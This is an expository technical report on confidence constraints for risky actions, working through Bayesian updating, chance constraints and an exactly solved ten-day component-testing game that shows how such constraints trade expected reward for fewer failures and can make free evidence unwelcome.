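# Requiring confidence in safety before a risky action: what it prevents and what it costs

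## Failure probabilities that are themselves uncertain

A confidence constraint forbids a risky action until the evidence makes it probable enough that the action is safe. Under such a rule, a pipeline operator may not raise the pressure until inspections make it 90% probable that the pipe is sound, and a regulator keeps driverless cars off the road until their test miles give enough confidence in their safety. The idea draws on decision theory and on reliability engineering, which estimates how often things break. These constraints usually make failures rarer, but they also block some actions that would have gone well. That loss varies greatly with the evidence an agent can collect before choosing.

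### Two kinds of uncertainty

If nobody knows whether a component fails in 1% or 50% of its uses, its failure probability (the chance that one use ends in failure) is itself uncertain. This example comes from *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021), which is about using a simulation model of a physical system to choose actions. Agrell, Dahl and Hafver (2023) later published the paper in *SN Applied Sciences*.

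The owner faces two kinds of uncertainty. Even an owner who knew the component was good could not predict whether the next use would be the one in a hundred that fails. This chance variation is called aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin for dice. The owner also does not know whether the component is good. That is already fixed, and more information could reveal it, so this uncertainty is called epistemic. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the person analysing it.

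A single number can hide the difference. If the owner thinks the two possibilities equally likely, the chance of failure on the next use is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50% = 25.5%, even though the component's actual failure rate is either 1% or 50%. A component known to fail in 25.5% of its uses would be equally risky for one use, but its owner would learn nothing about its failure rate by trying it out.

For this reason reliability engineers often treat the failure probability as an uncertain quantity with its own distribution. Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, show that the mean of this distribution is the overall failure probability (the 25.5% above), and add that engineers typically care about its upper percentiles as well. The spread can be wide. Li and colleagues analyze a structure whose strength averages 50 units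 and whose load averages 20. It fails with probability 0.27% if every parameter is known exactly. When they let the parameters vary within modest ranges, such as 45 to 55 for the average strength, the failure probability could lie anywhere between about 0.005% and 2.8%, a roughly 500-fold range.

Whether an uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatory depends partly on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call it epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or better models, and aleatory if not. Whether more data would help also depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden coin decides the outcome in one setting but has no influence in another, and all the data come from the setting where it has none. No amount of such data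 reveals how the coin landed, but one observation from the other setting reveals it completely. Similarly, bench trials at room temperature might never show whether a component survives frost, so an agent that had to be 90% sure it would before using it outdoors could run bench trials forever.

Some writers also dispute whether probabilities should be used for ignorance, and reserve them for aleatory uncertainty. According to *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025), most use them for ignorance too, either because they regard probability as a degree of belief or because doing so is practical. A confidence constraint requires this majority view, since "90% probable that the component is good" is a statement about belief.

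### Learning from one trial

Bayes' rule turns a belief held before some evidence into a belief that takes the evidence into account, which statisticians call the posterior. Suppose the owner starts with a 50% belief that the component is good, tries it once, and it works. A good component works with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.5, so

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.495}{0.745} \approx 66.4\%.$$

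The denominator is the overall chance of a success, and the numerator is the part of that chance that comes from good components. The trial hasn't changed the component, but the owner's estimate of the chance that the next use fails drops from 25.5% to 17.4%.

If the trial had failed, the same calculation would give 0.005/0.255, or about 2%. A failure changes the belief much more than a success does. Each success multiplies the odds that the component is good by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, while each failure multiplies them by 0.01/0.5, which divides them by 50. It therefore takes six successes to make up for one failure. Starting from even odds, three successes in a row raise the belief to 88.6%, and a fourth raises it to 93.9%.

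### Three rules for acting

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state of information the agent might be in. "Try the component once, use it if the trial succeeds, and otherwise leave it alone" is a policy. A policy's expected reward is its average total reward, weighted by the agent's probabilities.

Suppose a successful use earns 10 units, a failed use loses 20, and leaving the component alone earns nothing. Using a good component is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 on average, and using a bad one is worth −5. If the owner believes there is a 50% chance that the component is good, using it now has an expected reward of 2.35. If the owner can first run one free and harmless trial, the best policy is to use the component only if the trial succeeds, and the expected reward rises to 3.55. The difference, 1.20, is the trial's value of information, which is the change in expected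 reward from receiving the evidence before deciding.

The simplest of the three rules is to choose whichever policy $\pi$ has the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi).$$

With the payoffs above, an agent following this rule uses the component whenever it is more than 34% confident that the component is good. At 34%, the average gain from a good component balances the average loss from a bad one.

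A confidence constraint keeps the same objective but shrinks the choice. The agent maximises $J(\pi)$ among the policies that take the risky action only when

$$P(\text{safety property} \mid \text{evidence}) > c,$$

where $c$ is the confidence threshold. In *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* the safety property is that the component works 99% of the time, and the threshold is 0.9. From an even start, then, the agent needs four straight successes before it may use the component. The same form turns up in robotics. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) sets out a planning method in which the probability that the robot is in a safe state, given what it currently believes, has to stay at or above a threshold at every step. Engineers who put a limit on an upper percentile are also using a confidence constraint,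 whether or not they call it one: keeping the 95th percentile of the failure probability below 1% amounts to being at least 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1%.

The mean-plus-spread rule works with the distribution of the failure probability $p_f$ more directly. The agent maximises $J(\pi)$ among the policies that take the risky action only when

$$E[p_f \mid \text{evidence}] + k \cdot \mathrm{Std}(p_f \mid \text{evidence}) < L.$$

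Here $E$ is the mean, $\mathrm{Std}$ is the standard deviation (how widely the possible values scatter around the mean), $k$ is a chosen multiple and $L$ is the limit. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* uses $k = 2$. After one successful trial, the component's failure probability has a mean of 17.4% and a standard deviation of 23.1%, so the left-hand side is 63.7%. That is higher than the component's failure probability can be, which matters more in the pipeline case. Bae, Kim and Jang (2018), in *Reliability-based design optimization under sampling uncertainty*, similarly build a conservative estimate of a failure probability from its mean and an upper confidence limit.

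For a component with only two possible failure rates, a confidence constraint and a limit on the mean plus two standard deviations can be made to agree exactly. At a 90% belief that the component is good, the failure probability has a mean of 5.9% and a standard deviation of 14.7%, so a limit of 35.3% permits use in the same situations as a confidence threshold of 0.9. The rules can disagree once the failure probability can take more than two values, because the confidence constraint depends only on how much probability lies below a cutoff, while the mean-plus-spread rule also depends on how far above the cutoff the rest lies.

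### Chance constraints

Confidence constraints are easy to mix up with an older and more common tool, the chance constraint, which limits how probable it is that a plan violates some requirement. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, trace it to a project for Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company had to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil while demand depended on the weather. Its policy was to meet all demand, but some cold spells would have been beyond its resources whatever it did. The planners therefore wanted a way to write down a policy that would hold almost all the time. In simplified notation their answer was

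$$P\big(g(x, b) \ge 0\big) \ge \alpha,$$

where $x$ is the decision, $b$ stands for the random quantities such as demand, $g(x, b) \ge 0$ means that the plan meets the requirement, and $\alpha$ is the prescribed probability.

Both kinds of constraint limit a probability, but they apply to different events. A chance constraint on the component would limit the probability that its next use fails, which combines the owner's ignorance with bad luck. A confidence constraint limits the probability that the component has some property, such as a failure probability of 1%.

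Chance constraints and confidence constraints can treat the same two components differently. The first component is known to fail in exactly 5% of its uses. The second is the one from before, now with a 92% belief that it is good, which puts its overall chance of failure at 4.9%. A chance constraint that caps the probability of failure at 5% accepts both. A constraint requiring 90% confidence that the failure probability is no more than 1% accepts the second and rejects the first, which certainly lacks that property. A constraint requiring 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 10% accepts the first, which certainly has that property, and rejects the second, for which confidence is only 92%. So a confidence constraint isn't simply a stricter chance constraint. Whoever writes one has to choose a property as well as a threshold, and the choice of property can decide which component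 passes.

Charnes and colleagues point out that the probability in a chance constraint can be either a total probability, fixed before anything happens, or conditional on what the agent has observed so far. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) criticizes constraints imposed only at the start of a plan because they account for the agent's later beliefs only through their average. A plan can then satisfy the limit overall even if some branches lead to points where the agent has good reason to think it is in danger.

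### What a constraint costs

A constraint can never raise the best attainable expected reward. Write $\Pi$ for the set of all policies and $\Pi_C$ for those that obey the constraint. Then

$$\Pi_C \subseteq \Pi, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J(\pi) \le \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

The constraint only removes policies. Nothing changes if the best policy is still allowed; otherwise the agent has to choose one that is no better. In this case and every later one, the cost of a constraint is the difference in value between the best policy overall and the best allowed policy.

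With the made-up payoffs and a confidence threshold of 0.9, the constrained owner does worse than the unconstrained owner by 2.35 when no trial is available, because only the unconstrained owner can use the component. The gap grows to 3.55 if both owners get one free trial, because the unconstrained owner benefits from the evidence while the constrained owner still can't reach 90% confidence. With three free trials the gap is 4.39, and with four it is zero. Four successes are enough to satisfy the constraint, and even one failure in four would make the unconstrained owner decide against using the component, so both owners follow the same policy.

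The inequality concerns expected reward calculated from the agent's own probabilities and payoffs. If the agent is overconfident, or if its payoffs omit most of the harm from a failure, a constraint may well improve actual outcomes. The payoffs are often the weak point. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013) caps a plan's probability of failure, an approach it takes from the engineering of risky systems where people regard assigning a value to failure as infeasible or undesirable.

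For a single choice between using the component and leaving it alone, a confidence threshold has the same effect as a larger loss from failure. If a failed use lost about 160 units instead of 20, an owner who maximises expected reward would also refuse to use the component until the belief that it is good passed 90%. The two are no longer equivalent once the agent can gather evidence first, because an owner who loses 160 units from a failure will give up more reward to avoid one than an owner who loses 20 and is forbidden to act below the threshold.

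## A component that can be tested, replaced or used

The component that fails in either 1% or 50% of its uses comes from a small planning game in *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins*. An agent owns one such component and has ten days. It doesn't know whether the component is good or bad, and it starts from even odds. Each day it picks one of four actions:

- test the component, which costs \$10,000 and shows whether it works that day;
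- use the component, which earns \$1 million if it works and loses \$1 million if it fails;
- replace the component for \$100,000 with a new one, which again has an even chance of being good;
- stop, after which the agent neither gains nor loses anything more.

Testing, using or replacing the component takes a whole day. If the component fails in use, the agent loses a million, but the game continues and the agent can keep the component or replace it. Tests and uses both show whether the component worked that day, and differ only in their payoffs.

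Agrell and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for good policies because most practical problems cannot be solved exactly. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions over many simulated runs and learns which ones bring the most total reward. Engineers like to combine this method with a digital twin, a simulation model tied to data from one particular physical system. According to the review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), they can then try out actions and failure conditions in the model before the policy controls the real equipment. The agent that Agrell and colleagues trained without any constraint had a failure in about half of its runs. They also considered a version with the confidence threshold of 0.9.

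A learned policy is an approximation, so a failure rate of about half might only mean that the training went badly. This game is small enough to solve exactly, which makes it possible to check this. The solution below was calculated for this report from the game's rules and is not taken from the paper.

### Why the unconstrained agent never tests

The agent needs to remember only two numbers, the days left and its current belief that the component is good. The belief is a single number from 0 to 1 because the component has only two possible states. Planning over beliefs is standard when the true state is hidden. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence.

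Call the belief $b$. The component works on a given day with probability $0.99b + 0.5(1-b) = 0.5 + 0.49b$. In millions of dollars, a use is therefore worth

$$(0.5 + 0.49b) - (0.5 - 0.49b) = 0.98b$$

on average. That is 0.98 for a component known to be good and exactly zero for one known to be bad. It is never negative.

Any policy that includes a test can be improved by having the agent use the component instead, then respond to a success or failure as it would have to the same test result. The two results have the same probabilities and lead to the same beliefs either way, and the same number of days remains. Only that day's reward changes, from a certain loss of 0.01 to an average gain of $0.98b$. Each replacement improves the policy by at least \$10,000, so the best policy has no tests. The agent also has no reason to stop early, because it can always keep using the component at an expected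 reward of zero or more.

The proof relies on the payoffs. In the tiger problem, a textbook example used in MIT lecture slides (2025), a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gains 10, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 and is right 85% of the time. Opening a door straight away is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. After one roar, the agent is 85% sure which door is safe, but opening it still loses 6.5 on average. Two roars from the same side raise the belief to 97%, and opening then gains about 6.7 on average. An agent that only maximizes expected reward will therefore listen first, despite the penalty. It would also accept a penalty for testing the component if failures were bad enough.

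Many problems also force a choice between collecting a reward and learning. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) gives an example with a safe action, which brings a steady reward but teaches the agent nothing, and an exploratory action, which brings no reward that day but reveals which of two worlds the agent is in. Without a confidence constraint, the component's owner doesn't face this choice, because using the component brings both reward and information. The constraint creates the choice because, below the threshold, the owner can learn about the component only on days that bring no reward.

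### Solving the game from the last day

Backward induction solves a game like this by starting with the last day, where the best action is obvious, and then working back one day at a time. Let $V_n(b)$ be the expected reward of the best policy with $n$ days left and belief $b$, in millions of dollars, and let $V_0(b) = 0$. With tests and early stops ruled out, the unconstrained agent has only two options each day, use or replacement:

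$$V_n(b) = \max\big\{\,0.98b + p\,V_{n-1}(b^+) + (1-p)\,V_{n-1}(b^-),\;\; -0.1 + V_{n-1}(0.5)\,\big\}.$$

Here $p = 0.5 + 0.49b$ is the chance of a success, and $b^+$ and $b^-$ are the beliefs after a success and a failure.

On the last day the agent uses whatever component it has, so a new one is worth 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. With two days left, using the current component on both days is worth $1.96b$, while replacing it and then using the new one is worth −0.1 + 0.49 = 0.39. The agent therefore replaces the component if its belief $b$ is below about 20%. For a new component $b$ is 50%, so the agent uses it on both days, which is worth 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98.

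With three days left and a new component, the agent uses it. A success, which has a probability of 74.5%, raises the belief to 66.4% and makes the last two days worth 1.302. A failure lowers the belief to 2%, and the agent does best to replace the component, which is worth 0.39. The total is

$$0.49 + 0.745 \times 1.302 + 0.255 \times 0.39 = 1.56.$$

Continuing in this way to the first day gives 0.49 + 0.745 × 6.98 + 0.255 × 5.19 = 7.01. Here 6.98 is the value of the nine remaining days after a success, and 5.19 is their value after a failure, when the agent spends the second day and \$100,000 on a new component.

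So the best unconstrained policy is to use the component from the first morning. After a first failure the agent replaces it, unless it had already worked at least five times or too few days remain for a replacement to pay off. The agent avoids any failure only if the first component works on all ten days, which happens with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.99^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.5^{10} = 45.3\%.$$

It therefore has at least one failure in 54.7% of runs, which fits the failure rate of about half that Agrell and colleagues found. Their agent wasn't badly trained, at least in this respect, because even the best policy fails about half the time when the penalty for a failure is no larger than the reward for a success.

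### Four successes before the first use

With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the agent has to test a new component until four straight successes bring its confidence to 93.9%. The component therefore can't earn anything before its fifth day.

With four days left or fewer, a new component is worth nothing to this agent, so the agent stops. With five days left, the component passes all four tests with probability 51.2%, and a single use is then worth 0.98 × 0.939 = 0.92, which gives an expected value of 0.471 before test fees. The fees average 0.029, since the agent gives up after the first failed test and often pays for fewer than four, so the net value is 0.44. If a component fails a test with six or more days left, the agent buys another, because replacing it takes one day and still leaves time for four tests and a use.

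For the full ten days the calculation fits on one line:

$$2.754 - 0.029 + 0.255(1.976) + 0.130(1.356) + 0.067(0.808) + 0.036(0.342) = 3.47.$$

The 2.754 is what the agent expects to earn with the first component on days five to ten, up to its first failure. It is 0.49 times the sum of $0.99^4$ through $0.99^9$, because only good components earn anything on average and they must have worked on every earlier day. The four products cover the cases in which the component first fails on its first, second, third or fourth test. Each multiplies the probability of that case by the value of starting again with a new component, minus the \$100,000.

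The same calculation for shorter games gives these values for a new component, in millions of dollars:

| Days left | No constraint | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.92 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 3.67 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 4.47 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 5.29 | 2.08 |
| 9 | 6.14 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 7.01 | 3.47 |

The constraint takes away all of the reward in a four-day game, 85% of it in a five-day game and about half in a ten-day game. The agent loses most of this reward at the start, while it looks for a component it is allowed to use. A longer game gives it more time to earn reward with the component it finds.

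A failure in use effectively ends the constrained agent's game. It can happen on day five at the earliest, and replacing the component and testing the new one four times would take up the remaining five days. Continuing to test the failed component doesn't help either, because it would need nine successes in total to get back above 90%. Nine successes and a failure would fill all ten days, leaving none for another use. So the agent stops, and no run contains more than one failure.

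### The price of a higher threshold

Stricter thresholds work the same way but require more tests. A threshold of 0.95 requires five successes in a row, which raise the belief to 96.8%, and a threshold of 0.99 requires seven, which raise it to 99.2%. The table shows the best policy under each rule, also calculated for this report.

| Confidence threshold | Straight successes before use | Expected reward | Chance of at least one failure in use | Average number of uses |
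|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | \$7.01 million | 54.7% | 9.1 |
| 0.90 | 4 | \$3.47 million | 8.3% | 3.7 |
| 0.95 | 5 | \$2.72 million | 5.0% | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 7 | \$1.39 million | 1.9% | 1.5 |

The first increase in the threshold costs much less per unit of risk removed than the later ones. Going from no constraint to a threshold of 0.9 costs about \$76,000 for each percentage point taken off the chance of a failure. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 costs about \$230,000 per point, and going from 0.95 to 0.99 costs about \$430,000. Each increase is worth its cost only if a failure does enough harm beyond the million-dollar loss already counted in the payoffs.

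The threshold is also a cruder control than it looks, because the agent's belief moves in jumps. Raising the threshold from 0.89 to 0.93 changes nothing, since four successes satisfy both. Raising it from 0.93 to 0.94, which someone might do as a matter of taste, requires a fifth test that costs the agent three quarters of a million dollars.

### Where the money goes

At a threshold of 0.9, the agent loses \$3.54 million of expected reward. Test fees account for just over 1% of that loss, since the agent runs 4.7 tests on average, which cost \$47,000. It also spends less on replacements than the unconstrained agent, \$62,000 compared with \$87,000.

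Almost all of the loss comes from days on which the constrained agent doesn't use a component. The unconstrained agent uses one on 9.1 of the ten days and nets \$7.10 million, before it pays for replacements. The constrained agent uses one on 3.7 days and nets \$3.58 million. It spends its other days on tests (4.7) and replacements (0.6), or has already stopped (0.9). It earns more per use, \$956,000 against \$778,000, because it rarely uses a bad component, but not nearly enough to make up for the missing days. Cheaper tests would therefore hardly help the agent, while tests that took an hour instead of a day would help it a great deal.

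How the agent schedules its tests also matters. According to *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026), classical methods in reliability engineering typically fix the test plan before testing begins. In the component game under the 0.9 threshold, an agent that had to run all four tests on a component before looking at the results would expect \$2.88 million, while an agent that looks after each test expects \$3.47 million. The difference of about \$0.6 million comes mainly from dropping failed components sooner, since a quarter of new components fail their first test.

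The drawback of looking early is that a few results can mislead. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026) compares reliability estimates made while a system's failures were still being recorded with estimates made from the complete record. The early estimates were much more variable. Two unusually short gaps between failures near the start produced a very low reliability estimate, and according to the paper, maintenance decisions made at that stage may be much more conservative than the full record would suggest. The owner of a component can be misled in a similar way. A good component fails at least one of its first four tests 3.9% of the time, and the agent then throws it away and needs at least five more days to replace it and qualify the next one.

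### Why failures become rarer

The constraint moves early failures from use into testing, without making components more reliable. The first component has a 48.8% chance of failing at least once in its first four days, whether the agent is testing it or using it. The unconstrained agent has these failures in use, and in 89% of the runs in which it has any failure, the first one comes within those four days. The constrained agent has the same failures during tests, where each costs \$10,000 instead of \$1 million. Manufacturers similarly run new electronics under supervision before selling them, so that the weak ones fail in the factory.

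By the time the constrained agent uses a component, most of the bad ones are gone. The chance that the first use fails is 0.939 × 1% + 0.061 × 50% = 4.0%, compared with 25.5% for the unconstrained agent. The threshold caps the constrained agent's chance at 5.9%, which is the chance of failure when its belief that the component is good is exactly 90%.

Better components account for more of the reduction in failures than fewer uses do. The constrained agent averages 0.083 failures in use per run, about a twelfth of the unconstrained agent's 1.01. Failures per use fall by a factor of five, from 11.1% to 2.2%, and the number of uses falls by a factor of 2.4, which together give the twelvefold reduction. An agent that worked less often without testing anything would get only the 2.4-fold reduction.

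Judging the rule by failures alone has a weakness, because an agent that stopped on the first day would never have a failure. An extremely high threshold makes the agent do this. With a threshold of 0.999, for example, the agent would need eleven straight successes, which is more than the number of days in the game, so it would earn nothing. The stricter thresholds in the table already have some of this effect. At 0.99, the agent uses a component only 1.5 times on average.

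### What the threshold guarantees

If the agent's starting probabilities are right, fewer than one in ten of the components it accepts for use are bad. The agent accepts a component only when the probability that it is bad, given its test record, is below 10%. The share of bad components among all those accepted is a weighted average of these probabilities, so it is also below 10%. In the ten-day game, every accepted component has the same record, four successes in a row, and the share is 6.1%.

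The agent tests until its belief passes the threshold and then stops. In traditional significance testing this practice, called optional stopping, produces too many false positives, because researchers can keep collecting data until the result looks good. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) shows that posterior probabilities don't suffer from it in the same way. Suppose someone collects data under any stopping rule and ends up with odds of 15 to 1 in favour of a hypothesis. Across all the cases that end with those odds, weighted by the starting probabilities, the hypothesis is true 15 times as often as it is false.

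They also prove a bound that doesn't depend on the starting odds. For the component, it concerns how many times more probable the test results are if the component is good than if it is bad. If the component is bad, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 9 is at most 1 in 9, however long the agent keeps testing. From even odds, a ratio of 9 corresponds to a belief of exactly 90% that the component is good, so even an agent with unlimited time would let through at most 11% of the bad components. In the ten-day game it lets through one in sixteen, the chance that a coin lands heads four times running.

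A wrong prior (the probability held before any evidence) doesn't affect the share of bad components that get through, but it can make our estimate of the share of accepted components that are bad wrong. Suppose that 500 of a thousand new components are good. About 480 of the good ones pass four tests, and so do 31 of the 500 bad ones, so 94% of those that pass are good. If only 100 of the thousand are good, about 96 of them pass, along with 56 of the 900 bad ones, and only 63% of those that pass are good. The tests are as informative as before, but there are many more bad components to slip through.

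An agent that still believed in even odds would have no warning of this. It would report 93.9% confidence after four successes while 37% of its accepted components were bad, and its first use would fail 19% of the time instead of 4%. Over the whole game, though, its chance of a failure would rise only from 8.3% to 12.0%, because most components would now fail a test and the agent would use far fewer. Its expected reward would drop to \$0.69 million. An agent that knew the true share would require seven straight successes and expect \$0.25 million. The mistaken agent would earn more on average, but it would accept components whose true chance of being good was below its threshold.

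In principle, the agent could notice its mistake, because if several replacements in a row failed their tests, that would be evidence that good components are rare. It can't do this in the game, where the rules give each new component a one-half chance of being good and the agent takes this as known. A more careful agent would also treat the share of good components as uncertain and revise its estimate as it went along, although in ten days it would see too few components to learn much.

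Hendriksen and colleagues similarly distinguish exploratory work from decisions involving money or health. They argue that a guarantee that holds only on average over the prior is too weak for high-stakes decisions, since most researchers would admit that their priors are far from perfect and chosen partly for convenience. This warning applies directly to confidence constraints, which are meant for high-stakes decisions.

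Simulations by de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show how this can go wrong. In one, a researcher uses a standard prior over the size of the effect to test whether a new fertilizer changes the average height of wheat from one metre. When they drew the true effects from that prior, the stated odds matched the actual odds, even if the researcher stopped as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1. They also fixed the true average at 1.3 metres, an effect that was plausible under the prior. The stated odds were then only slightly off with a fixed number of observations. With optional stopping, they were significantly higher on average than the actual odds.

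The component game has a prior of this kind built in, which is that every bad component works exactly half the time. Suppose instead that half of all components are good, as the agent believes, but that the others work 80% of the time. These have a 41% chance of passing four tests, compared with 6% for components that work half the time. After four successes the agent still computes a belief of 93.9%, but 30% of the components it accepts are now bad. Even though bad components now fail only one use in five instead of one in two, the first use of an accepted component fails 6.7% of the time, which is above the 5.9% ceiling that the threshold seemed to set. To be 90% sure that a component works 99% of the time and not 80%, the agent would need eleven straight successes, but the game lasts only ten days.

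## A free test that a constrained agent would pay to avoid

An agent that loses only \$1 million from a failure has no reason of its own to wait for 90% confidence that an action is safe. If failures cost more than that, correcting the payoffs seems simpler than imposing the constraint. The two remedies are equivalent for a single decision, but once the agent can collect more evidence, the constraint may give it a reason to refuse a free test.

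### The failure cost behind a threshold

Suppose the agent has one day left and no chance to test. A success still earns \$1 million, but a failure now costs $F$ million. If the agent's belief that the component is good is $b$, using it is worth

$$(0.5 + 0.49b) - F(0.5 - 0.49b)$$

million dollars on average. The agent breaks even when

$$F = \frac{0.5 + 0.49b}{0.5 - 0.49b}.$$

For a belief of 0.9 this is 0.941/0.059, or about 15.9. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 therefore acts as if a failure cost \$15.9 million. The implied cost is \$28 million for a threshold of 0.95 and \$66 million for 0.99. If a failure cost more than \$99 million, the agent would leave alone even a component it knew was good, because good components still fail one time in a hundred.

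The same equation turns a price into a threshold:

$$b^* = \frac{0.5}{0.49} \cdot \frac{F-1}{F+1}.$$

At the game's original price of \$1 million the break-even belief is zero, which is why the unconstrained agent uses whatever component it has.

Medical treatment thresholds come from weighing benefits against harms in this way. If a treatment does a sick patient $B$ units of good and a healthy one $H$ units of harm, a doctor who thinks the patient is sick with probability $p$ should treat when $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)H$, or equivalently when $p$ is above $H/(B+H)$. A treatment that helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy is worth giving at any probability of sickness above 10%.

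In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) consider a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test first and act on the result. They derive two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat at once above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

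The component has two such thresholds as well. Suppose a failure costs \$15.9 million, one test is available at the usual \$10,000, and the component would be used once after it. The agent should leave the component alone if its belief is below 82.2%, because even a successful test would not make the use worthwhile. It should use the component untested if its belief is above 99.5%, and pay for the test if its belief is between the two. After four successes, the agent's belief is 93.9%, well inside this range, but a confidence threshold of 0.9 would let it skip the test.

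### A fifth test

With the original payoffs, a failure loses \$1 million, and the confidence threshold is 0.9. A component has passed four tests and the agent has time to use it once. Someone offers a fifth test that costs no money and doesn't take up the day.

If the agent declines, it uses the component, which is worth 0.98 × 0.939 = 0.920, or \$920,000. If it accepts, the component passes with probability 96.0%, and the agent uses it just as it would have done anyway. With probability 4.0% the component fails the test and the belief drops to 23.5%. The constraint then forbids the use. But by the agent's own payoffs a use at that belief is still worth 0.98 × 0.235 = 0.230, or \$230,000. Accepting the test therefore changes the agent's expected reward by

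$$-0.0399 \times 0.230 = -0.0092$$

million dollars. The agent would pay up to \$9,200 to avoid a free test.

With the test, the agent uses only components that pass, which lowers the chance of a failure in use from 4.0% to 2.5%.

An agent with no constraint but a failure cost of \$15.9 million sees the same offer very differently:

| Cost of a failure | Constraint | Value without the test | Value with the test | Value of the test |
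|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 million | None | \$920,000 | \$920,000 | \$0 |
| \$1 million | Threshold 0.9 | \$920,000 | \$911,000 | −\$9,200 |
| \$15.9 million | None | \$323,000 | \$544,000 | \$220,000 |

The constrained agent and the agent with the higher failure cost would both use the component if it passes the test and leave it alone if it fails, but they disagree about whether that is an improvement. At a belief of 23.5%, using the component has an expected value of −\$5.5 million if a failure costs \$15.9 million, so a failed test saves the agent with the higher failure cost from a very bad bet. The constrained agent still counts a failure as \$1 million when it adds up its reward, so it considers the same bet a good one that it isn't allowed to take.

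The constrained agent's choices imply two inconsistent costs of failure. Refusing the test makes sense only if a failure costs less than \$1.6 million, the break-even cost at a belief of 23.5%. For a single use, a threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if a failure costs about ten times that. The test would also reduce the chance of a failure by 1.5 percentage points at about \$6,000 a point, compared with about \$76,000 a point for moving from no constraint to a threshold of 0.9 in the ten-day game.

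The constrained agent's aversion to free tests begins abruptly at the threshold. After three successes its belief is 88.6%, and it can't use the component until it sees a fourth, so a free test is worth \$859,000 to it. After the fourth success, another free test has negative value. For the agent with the higher failure cost, the value of a free test only falls from \$302,000 to \$220,000.

The loss also depends on how many free tests are available. If the agent could run many more, nearly all good components that failed one test would regain clearance, and with unlimited tests the loss would disappear. A component with nine successes could fail once and still stay above 90%, so its owner would have no reason to avoid one more test.

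In the ten-day game the agent can't avoid evidence so easily, because every use shows whether the component works, but it would still like to. Suppose the first component passes its four tests, which leaves six days. The constrained agent uses the component until the first failure and then stops, so it expects to earn \$5.38 million. If it didn't learn the results until the game was over, its belief would stay at 93.9%, the constraint would let it use the component on all six days, and it would expect \$5.52 million. It would therefore pay up to \$136,000 to have the failure alarm disconnected, which would roughly double the average number of failures over those six days, from 0.12 to 0.24.

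### Why free evidence normally helps

None of this can happen with an agent that simply maximizes expected reward (expected utility, in decision theory). The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent always does at least as well by collecting free evidence as by ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

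The proof is short. Write $U(a \mid e)$ for the expected utility of action $a$ after evidence $e$. An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each result. An agent that decides now has to choose one action for all of them. Therefore

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a \mid e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,U(a \mid e).$$

The left side can't be smaller, because the agent can look at the evidence and then do what it was going to do anyway. It is larger if some possible result would make a different action better. For the component, no test result changes the best action when a failure costs \$1 million, so the test is worth zero. When a failure costs \$15.9 million, a failed test changes the best action, and the test is worth \$220,000.

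A confidence constraint takes away the option of ignoring the evidence. The agent no longer chooses from all actions after each result but only from a set $A(e)$ that depends on the result:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_{a \in A(e)} U(a \mid e).$$

This sum can be smaller than the value of deciding now, because an action that the rule permits now may not be in $A(e)$ after the test. For example, the rule lets the agent use the component after four successes but forbids it if a fifth test fails, even though the agent would still prefer to use it.

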